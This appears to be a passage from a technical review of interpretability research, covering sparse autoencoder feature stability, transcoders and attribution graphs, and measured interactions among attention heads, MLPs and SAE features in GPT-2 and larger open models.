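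The training objective causes this kind of disagreement. The scores above add up to 10, whereas a single feature pointing along (1, 0, 0) would need a score of only 6. When Delisle and Tan penalized large scores in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward had a similar effect in every model with the problem. Even then, only 44 to 68 percent of features recurred across whole dictionaries.

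Groups of features may be more stable than single features. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features often do not recur, but the subspaces they span mostly do. That would make groups better candidates for parts, just as chromosomes were better candidates than genes.

Dictionaries of different sizes also yield different features, because larger ones tend to split a feature into narrower versions. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". Many features seemed to promote that word, but none was active on all twelve prompts. Such features became less general as dictionary size increased.

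### Features that need more than one dimension

An SAE feature is a single direction, but some of what a network represents may need several directions together. Engels and other colleagues reported circular representations in Mistral and Llama models in an earlier 2024 paper. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Sunday at (1, 0), Monday at (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday at (0.62, −0.78). Monday and Saturday have the same first coordinate, so telling them apart requires the second.

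An SAE could reproduce the points for all seven days with one feature per day, or with four features that point up, down, left and right. Reconstruction gives no reason to regard either set as the real parts. Both sets also obscure the fact that moving one day forward is the same rotation whatever the starting day.

Addition is a less artificial case. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resemble entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark had started from the geometry of number representations in language models, and found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the models' accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts describe essentially the same method, and say their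 own features are not guaranteed to divide it up most compactly.

### Adding products of features

Koromilas and colleagues question the addition in the decoder. An ordinary SAE with features for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish Starbucks from a text that happens to involve both, unless it also has a separate feature for the company. Their alternative, PolySAE, keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products of scores to the decoder:

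x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Each pair of features has its own direction bᵢⱼ and each triple has a direction cᵢⱼₖ. λ₂ and λ₃ set how much these terms count. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds the pair directions from a small shared set of directions, typically 64, and does the same for triples. In GPT-2 this makes the SAE only about 3 percent larger.

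If "star" has a score of 2, "coffee" has a score of 3 and λ₂ is 1, their product contributes 6 times the pair's direction. Decoding the two features in separate groups and adding the results would omit this contribution, so even the reconstructed vector now fails the reaggregation condition. An ordinary SAE with a Starbucks feature could meet the condition for the same activation, so the failure is due at least as much to the choice of parts as to the network.

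PolySAE did not reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs, as it should have if the lack of products were a major cause of SAE error. In all 12 combinations of four models and three SAE designs, its share of loss recovered was within 0.003 of the ordinary SAE's, and its squared error was often slightly higher. This counts against simple products as an explanation of the nonlinear error, though products built from so few shared directions may miss a lot.

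PolySAE's features individually carried more usable information. When Koromilas and colleagues predicted labels, such as a text's language or topic, from the single best feature, accuracy (F1 score) rose by about 8 points on average. Much of this advantage disappears when the classifier can use more features. For GPT-2 with TopK, the gap fell from 10.8 points with one feature to 2.4 with five.

They also checked whether the products only reflect which features tend to appear together. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the pair occurred (r = 0.06). GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and scored 12 percent as matching a combined concept very well.

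The steering experiment is less informative about products than Koromilas and colleagues suggest. They tried to steer GPT-2 toward 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of them. But they added only the sum of the two features' own directions, without the product term, so the result is evidence that PolySAE learns better individual directions.

### Replacing the MLPs

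SAEs describe an activation but not how the network computed it. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ),

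where a(1) contains the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. Each feature has a threshold and stays at zero below it.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a full replacement model, in which the attention heads and normalization steps still run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model built with it predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original's prediction was correct but had less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

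Results vary widely in other tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts for studying how agents use memory. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer performed close to its original level when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' explanation that errors compound, since an error in one layer changes what the features in later layers receive.

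### Attribution graphs

To explain the original model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, this model takes its attention patterns and normalization statistics from the original's run on that prompt, and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. This guarantees that its activations and output match the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

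An attribution graph shows how the local model arrives at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

the source's activation times the strength of the connection. With attention and normalization fixed, these values add up exactly to the target's input.

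The target feature's output is not additive, because the feature has a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the feature receives 1.5 and 1 from two other features and 1 from an error node. Its input is 3.5, which is above the threshold, so it outputs 3.5. Removing any one source brings the input below 3 and turns the feature off, so the output falls by 3.5 even though the removed edge contributed only 1 or 1.5.

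Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Researchers use two scores to measure how often this happens. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt instead of to an error. If 80 percent of the input at every step comes from features and tokens, 64 percent of the influence can be traced back through two steps and 41 percent through four.

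Cross-layer transcoders shorten these paths. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for open cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

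But shorter paths can misrepresent the network. Because a feature can write to every later layer, it may skip steps that the original network performs in sequence. In *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a forum post about a small logical network with a known mechanism, the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behavior. The usual practice of training transcoders to activate few features encouraged this.

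Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. A graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. The researchers also compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that the errors in size come from holding the normalization constant.

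Researchers usually group related features by hand to make a graph readable. The edges into and out of a group can still be summed, so grouping preserves the attributions, but it can hide differences among the group's members. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and computes both scores for grouped features only, so anything left out of the groups lowers the scores.

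### What the fixed quantities leave unexplained

The graphs trace the information that attention carries between tokens but don't show why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step, in which an attention head finds that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

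The graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about a familiar name. To find out why the model answered, a researcher has to guess which inactive features to include, for example by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

Including attention would make the edges non-additive, because an attention score is a product of quantities from two tokens. If a feature for "the current word is Aunt" supplies 2 and a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" supplies 3, the score is 6, and removing either feature reduces it to 0. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing the score to pairs of features instead of single features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

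## Interactions among attention heads and MLP layers

Researchers can test the linearity condition by removing several attention heads or MLPs together and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The most detailed comparisons test GPT-2 small on two simple tasks, because researchers had already identified which of its components matter for those tasks.

### The name task and its circuit

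The name task in the attribution patching experiments is called indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary", and the plausible wrong answer is the subject, "John". Researchers usually measure the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In 2023, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2. They call these heads a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behavior, and they sorted them into groups by function:

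| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Also detect the repeated name, by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are gone |
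| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the output away from the right name |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the backups only because they removed heads in groups. With the three name movers gone, the model still favored the right name, and other heads were now contributing to it. They labeled eight of these heads as backups using a cutoff that they themselves describe as arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers. (Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.)

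### Backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compared the joint effect of setting the outputs of this circuit's heads to zero with the sum of their individual effects. They averaged the results over four samples of 96 prompts. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
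| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Removing all 11 heads does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The excess comes from interaction between the two groups, since within each group the joint drop is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual drops. Removing the backups causes a drop of 0.30 while the name movers are present, but 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

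Removing these heads one at a time would understate their importance, because the average drop is only 0.10 for a name mover and 0.05 for a backup. Removing the name movers as a group would also understate it, because that lowers the margin by only about a tenth.

Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as approximately additive, without giving figures. Even exact additivity would not prove that the heads in such a set don't interact. The reason is a theorem by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, which breaks a joint effect down into the effects of single components and an interaction term for every group of two or more. For three components it reads

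D(abc) = D(a) + D(b) + D(c) + I(ab) + I(ac) + I(bc) + I(abc),

where D is the drop from removing the listed components and I is an interaction term. Eleven heads have 2,036 interaction terms, and the comparison of joint with summed effects gives only their total, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. The theorem is a piece of bookkeeping that holds for any readout of any system, so it doesn't predict how large the terms are in a transformer.

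To see how the network makes up for the missing name movers, Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads writes directly to the margin:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups triple their contribution, but the other heads compensate for at least as much of what was lost. The negative name movers probably account for part of this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one of them, head 10.7, hurts performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. The network therefore compensates partly by adding support for the right name and partly by no longer suppressing it.

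To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and prevented the backups from responding by holding them at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The response is also gradual. Removing one backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.05 with all the name movers present, 0.06 with one removed, 0.08 with two removed and 0.10 with all three removed. In that last case, the eight individual drops total about 0.82, less than the 1.02 lost when all the backups are removed together, so the backups apparently also back up one another.

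Normalization could have caused some of this growth, but the backups kept about 80 percent of it when the researchers held the divisor used in normalization at its original value.

### Finding a backup

In the intact network, ablation and gradients can't distinguish a perfect backup head from an irrelevant one. Suppose the readout is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main head is present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's output, normally 1. This is the same OR gate as in the one-neuron network. When q = 1, changing b has no effect, so both methods give the backup a score of zero, even though the whole readout depends on b when q = 0.

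Gong and colleagues therefore score each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. If the removed set consists of heads a and b, the growth in the effect of head u is

D(uab) − D(ab) − D(u) = I(ua) + I(ub) + I(uab).

Two measurements per candidate thus capture its interactions of every order with the removed heads, although they do not separate one interaction from another. (The ranking itself uses the size of the change in all the logits instead of the margin alone.)

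This ranking places a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. In the intact model, the figure is 60 percent for single ablation and 67 percent for the best gradient method. It is 76 percent for the effect measured only after the name movers are removed. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the documented backups ranked below chance, at about 40 percent, so the growth is not a general response to damage.

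Adding up only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers gives 93 percent, so interactions among three or more heads add very little to finding these particular backups.

The ranking is less successful at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups. The method may make mistakes, or the list of backups may be incomplete. Holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups, which suggests that at least some of the undocumented heads are backups missing from the list.

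The results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues also cast doubt on the list. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, they replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with different names, none of them repeated, rather than setting it to zero. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. The increase in effect came mostly from two heads that resemble name movers less. Removing head 10.2 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. Removing head 11.2 raised the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 once the name movers were disabled.

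The eight backups together still compensate in this test, but those two heads provide about four fifths of the growth. The average growth in the other study may be just as uneven, since Gong and colleagues report individual figures for only one documented backup, head 10.6, whose effect grew in both studies. Evidently, a head that does the same kind of work as the name movers does not always take over for them.

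### Chains and opposing heads

Backup accounts for a minority of the interactions in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads use information from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, so removing one of these earlier heads leaves them with less to pass on. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each S-inhibition head and each of these earlier heads, and found it was negative for all 36 pairs.

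The largest interaction was between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Replacing them separately lowers the margin by 1.08 and 1.21 (2.30 in total before rounding), but replacing both lowers it by only 1.79. If enough heads form a chain, the sum of their separate effects could exceed the model's whole performance.

The sign of the interaction reverses when the later head pushes the output away from the right name, as the negative name movers do. Much of their effect depends on the S-inhibition heads, and all eight pairs of heads from these two groups have positive interactions. Replacing S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the margin by 1.21, and replacing negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25. Replacing both lowers the margin by 0.60, although the separate effects sum to almost zero. Once head 8.6 has been replaced, head 10.7 does only about half as much harm, so replacing it raises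 the margin less.

The interaction term alone can't distinguish these pairs from redundant ones, and neither can a single score for how much a head interacts with the rest of the network.

Whole groups of heads can oppose each other in the same way. Replacing the 26 circuit heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The margin fell less with all 144 replaced on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, so they appear helpful when tested in the intact model. But once the circuit heads have been replaced, these 118 heads push the output toward the wrong name, and replacing them as well raises the margin by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, about as large as the intact margin Gong and colleagues measured on their own prompts.

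### The early MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit

In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending must be greater than 32. They described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. They did not test the MLPs jointly.

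Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced each MLP's output either with its average over sentences that start in a year ending in 01 or with its value on one such sentence. They measured the average logit of the endings greater than the starting year minus the average logit of the other endings.

| Pair | Interaction, average output | Interaction, single sentence |
|---|---|---|
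| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

In a simple chain, every interaction would be negative, as it is between the induction and S-inhibition heads. The four negative pairs fit a chain, but MLP 2 seems to overlap with both MLP 1 and MLP 3. When average outputs replace the removed layers' outputs, removing MLP 1 lowers the readout by 0.37 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.52, but removing both lowers it by 1.11, which is more than the sum of the separate drops (0.89).

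Adding the separate effects would thus underestimate the importance of MLPs 1 and 2 by about a fifth and overestimate that of any pair that includes MLP 0. No single correction factor would fix both errors. Each error has the same sign under both kinds of replacement.

### Breaking one head or restoring one head

The theorem on joint effects has a counterpart for single components, because even one head's measured effect includes its interaction with the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare breaking a head in a working run with restoring it in a broken run. In the broken run, the model reads the sentence with different names, and restoring a head means giving it the output it had on the original sentence. The effect of breaking a head equals the effect of restoring it plus the head's interaction with the rest of the network. The table shows both effects for some of the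 circuit's heads, with their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Group | Effect of restoring (rank) | Effect of breaking (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

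An analyst who only breaks heads would conclude that name mover 9.6 is harmful, because the working model does better without it. The S-inhibition and induction heads would seem irrelevant to an analyst who only restores heads. Restoring them has little effect partly because the broken run's sentence normally contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers can't copy "Mary" even when the signal identifying the repeated name is restored. Restoring a name mover does help, because its output already encodes "Mary".

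A different kind of restoration gives nearly the opposite result. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) kept the original sentence and replaced the outputs of ten heads from the circuit with averages. They then tested all 1,024 combinations of these heads switched on or off, using five samples of 30 prompts each. A head that is switched on recomputes its output from what the residual stream contains at that point.

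Switching on S-inhibition head 8.6 alone raises the margin by 0.47, while switching on name mover 9.9 alone lowers it by 0.05. The name mover probably does badly because the S-inhibition heads are still off, so it receives little information about which name to copy. The S-inhibition head can still influence the heads outside the group of ten, which include backups.

Head 9.9 therefore has an effect of 2.58, 0.29 or −0.05, depending on how researchers test it alone. All three numbers are valid. The first measures what the head's normal output can do in a broken run, the second what the working network loses without the head, and the third what the head can compute without the components it normally works with.

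### Synergy and redundancy

Because a head's effect depends so much on which other heads are present, Aghilar and colleagues summarize it with a range instead of a single number. They measure the gain from switching on each head with every combination of the other nine. Uniqueness is the head's smallest gain, redundancy is its gain when on alone minus its smallest gain, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain when on alone.

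| Head | Group | Smallest gain | Gain alone | Largest gain | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

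The researchers emphasize heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which help little alone but more in combination with the right heads. They describe these heads as nearly invisible to activation patching, which is true when patching switches on one head while the others are off. The more common method, breaking one head in a working network, does detect them. In tests by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, breaking these heads lowered the margin by 0.38, 0.29 and 0.45 respectively, which put all three among the top 12 of 144 heads.

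Aghilar and colleagues calculate the interaction between pairs of heads in each of the 256 combinations of the other eight heads. A pair's synergy is the strongest cooperation found in any combination, and its redundancy is the strongest overlap. Induction and S-inhibition heads have an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy, which agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between the same groups. The duplicate-token head and the induction head have a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, as one would expect of two ways to detect the same repeated name.

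A pair can score highly on both measures. In the ten-head experiment, pairs of the three name movers average 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, so two of them may cooperate in one setting and substitute for each other in another. These figures are extremes, not typical values, and they depend on which heads the experiment includes. With 26 heads, the averages are 0.20 and 0.24, so redundancy is slightly larger. Aghilar and colleagues state in places that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but their ten-head results show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

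Their main theoretical argument is that one signed number per pair can hide interactions entirely. Suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are on, and a removed input takes a random value. Knowing one or two inputs leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing all three determines it. Some standard pairwise measures give every pair a score of zero here, while others divide the three-way effect among the pairs, so that it looks like pairwise interactions. An analyst who tested every pair could still miss such a mechanism. The backup heads do not seem to be an example, since pairwise interactions were nearly enough to find them.

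### How far the results extend

The drops of 1.30 and 0.67 come from setting heads to zero, which may also remove constants that later components rely on. Gong and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with other replacements, but they repeated the search for backups using average outputs, outputs from other prompts, and random vectors with a matching mean and variance. The search's success rate stayed between 94 and 97 percent, while that of single ablation ranged from 60 to 75 percent. The finding that backups exist therefore depends little on the replacement method, but the measured size of the interaction may depend on it more.

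The choice of replacement prompt matters more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads in the small GPT-2 by the effects of breaking and restoring them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the two names were swapped and 0.51 when all the names were new. The swap results show little sign of interaction, but they also leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, because a swapped sentence still contains a repeated name in the same kind of position.

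All three studies get their most detailed results from the same 124-million-parameter model and the same task, so they are not three independent confirmations that heads interact in transformers generally. The name task is also unusually easy to analyze because the heads involved fall into distinct groups. Where functions are more spread out, an interaction between two heads may mix several relationships and be harder to interpret.

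There is some evidence that individual heads also interact with the rest of the network in larger models. On the name task, the correlation between the breaking and restoring rankings falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium, and on the Greater-Than task it falls to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. However, these correlations do not measure how far joint effects differ from the sum of the individual effects.

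Gong and colleagues came closer to testing that in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads, then removed ten more heads chosen by various methods and measured how much further the model's ability to repeat a sequence declined. Removing heads chosen by growth reduced this ability more than removing random heads in all eight models. But removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation reduced it even more in three of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, so removing one part at a time is not always a poor guide to what matters after a failure.

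Artificial test cases can understate how much components interact. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from human-written code, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between single components and the rest of the network in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

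## Interactions among features

A later attention head can read what an earlier one wrote, but the features of a single activation are all present at once, so none of them feeds another. If their effects on the output aren't additive, the interaction must arise in later layers. An SAE's decoder doesn't capture that interaction, even with the product terms that Koromilas and colleagues added, because it describes only how features combine in the activation.

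In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, an October 2026 preprint, Ma, Mei and Sala measured how the effects combine downstream in open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Retaining random subsets

For each prompt, the researchers choose one layer and one token position, and select the 16 features with the highest scores there. They then retain a random subset S of the 16 and remove the rest. If h is the original activation, zᵢ a feature's score and dᵢ its direction, the network continues from

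h(S) = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where the sum covers the selected features outside S. Weaker features and the SAE's error stay in place, so retaining all 16 gives back the original activation exactly. The readout is usually the logit difference between a right and a wrong token.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them per prompt, keeping each feature with probability 1/2. They fitted a first-order and a pairwise model to 256 of the measurements and tested the predictions on the other 128. The first-order model has 17 coefficients, one per feature plus a constant, and the pairwise model has 120 more.

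### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of the readout's variation across subsets that a model of a given order cannot explain:

SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best model of order r) / (variance of the readout).

SAR₁ is the fraction of the readout's variance that the best first-order model leaves unexplained, and SAR₂ is the same fraction for the best pairwise model. A SAR₁ of 0.05 means that adding up individual effects explains 95 percent of the variance. The typical error is still about 22 percent of the readout's standard deviation, the square root of 0.05.

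The AND and XOR functions from the one-neuron network show how the scale works. Over the four subsets of two inputs, AND outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, which have a variance of 3/16. The best first-order model predicts −1/4 with neither input, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both. Each prediction is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16, which is a third of the variance, and SAR₁ is 1/3. For XOR, the best first-order model predicts 1/2 whatever the inputs are, so it explains none of the variance and SAR₁ is 1.

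OR also scores 1/3, so the residual doesn't distinguish cooperation from redundancy. The residual depends too on how many parts the experimenter usually leaves in. If each input stays in with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, SAR₁ falls to 1/7 for AND and rises to 3/5 for OR.

Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about the measure. According to the first, if features stay or go independently of one another, SARᵣ is exactly the share of variance due to interactions among more than r features. At even odds, the part due to pairs is

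SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average interaction of the pair)² / (16 × variance),

where the average is over all the ways of retaining the other features. For AND the interaction is 1 in size, which gives 1/(16 × 3/16) = 1/3. For XOR it is 2, which gives 4/(16 × 1/4) = 1.

The formula squares each term, so interactions of opposite sign can't cancel, whereas they could in the comparison for groups of heads. If two features cooperate in some settings and overlap in others, their average interaction may be zero, but the difference between the settings counts as an interaction among three or more features. For example, the parity of three inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on, has a SAR₁ and a SAR₂ of 1.

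The second theorem concerns ranking. Someone choosing which features to keep may only need to know which of two subsets gives the higher readout. Ma and colleagues measure how often a model puts two random subsets in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose readouts differ more. For the best model of order r, this ordering error is at most SARᵣ. However, a small ordering error doesn't guarantee a small residual. The first-order model of AND has a residual of 1/3 but makes no ordering errors, because it correctly ranks both inputs together above every other subset.

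### Small residuals at late layers

The median SAR₁ across prompts was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior. This is unsurprising in networks whose later layers are nonlinear. It isn't an artifact of the method, because the residual was below one part in a trillion when the researchers replaced the readout with an additive function of the activation. In the 18 main settings (six behaviors in three models, at one fairly late layer each), the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up individual effects explained roughly 92 to 98 percent of the variance.

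Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions further. The rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on new subsets, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959 and increased in all 18 settings. The first-order model incorrectly predicted whether a subset would raise or lower the readout relative to the intact activation for an average of about 9 percent of subsets. Adding pairwise terms reduced that average to about 5 percent.

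A larger model can fit better simply because it has more coefficients, so the researchers also replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms. In all 18 settings, the ordering error was higher than with no extra terms. Extra coefficients alone therefore don't explain the improvement from the pairwise terms, although random three-feature terms are a weak baseline.

The pairwise model is probably better than its scores indicate. The standard formula for least squares predicts that fitting 137 coefficients to 256 measurements roughly doubles the error on new data compared with the best possible fit. It also predicts that the error falls by a factor of about 3.3 from 160 to 256 measurements, and the actual factor was 3.4. Much of the pairwise model's apparent error is therefore likely to come from sampling error rather than from interaction among three or more features.

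Other kinds of parts can be much less additive. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examines rows of MLP weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Removing one row alone raised the loss by only 0.022, and removing another alone raised it by only 0.006, yet the two interacted strongly. When the researchers weakened combinations of rows, a fitted additive model explained 52 percent of the variance on new combinations, while a model that included pairwise interactions explained 89 percent. Summing the separately measured effects gave slightly worse predictions than always predicting the average.

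### Rotating the features

Low residuals don't by themselves show that SAE features are good parts, because the later layers might respond almost additively to any way of dividing up this portion of the activation. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 mixtures, each a weighted sum of the originals. The weights come from a random rotation that preserves both the total of the contributions and the subspace they span. The rest of the network also stays the same, so only the decomposition differs.

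The choice of features can change the result even when the activation and the network stay the same. Suppose an activation of (1, 1, 1) is the sum of three features, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network passes each coordinate through its own ReLU and adds the outputs. Retaining one, two or three features gives an output of 1, 2 or 3, which is exactly additive. The mixtures (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also add up to (1, 1, 1). Retaining one of these gives 4/3, because the ReLU turns its negative coordinate into zero, while retaining two gives 2 and retaining all three gives 3. Removing one mixture therefore lowers the output by 1, but removing two lowers it by 5/3 instead of 2. SAR₁ is 0 for the original features and about 0.03 for the mixtures.

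The table gives the median SAR₁ over 100 prompts, first for SAE features and then for random rotations.

| Behavior | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choice of pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Factual completion | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
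| Name task | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

SAE features had a lower residual than the typical rotation in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the residuals were 0.0218 for SAE features and 0.1196 for the typical rotation. Two comparisons were nearly tied. SAE features had the lower residual on 54 percent of prompts for number comparison in Mistral and on 66 percent for the name task in Gemma.

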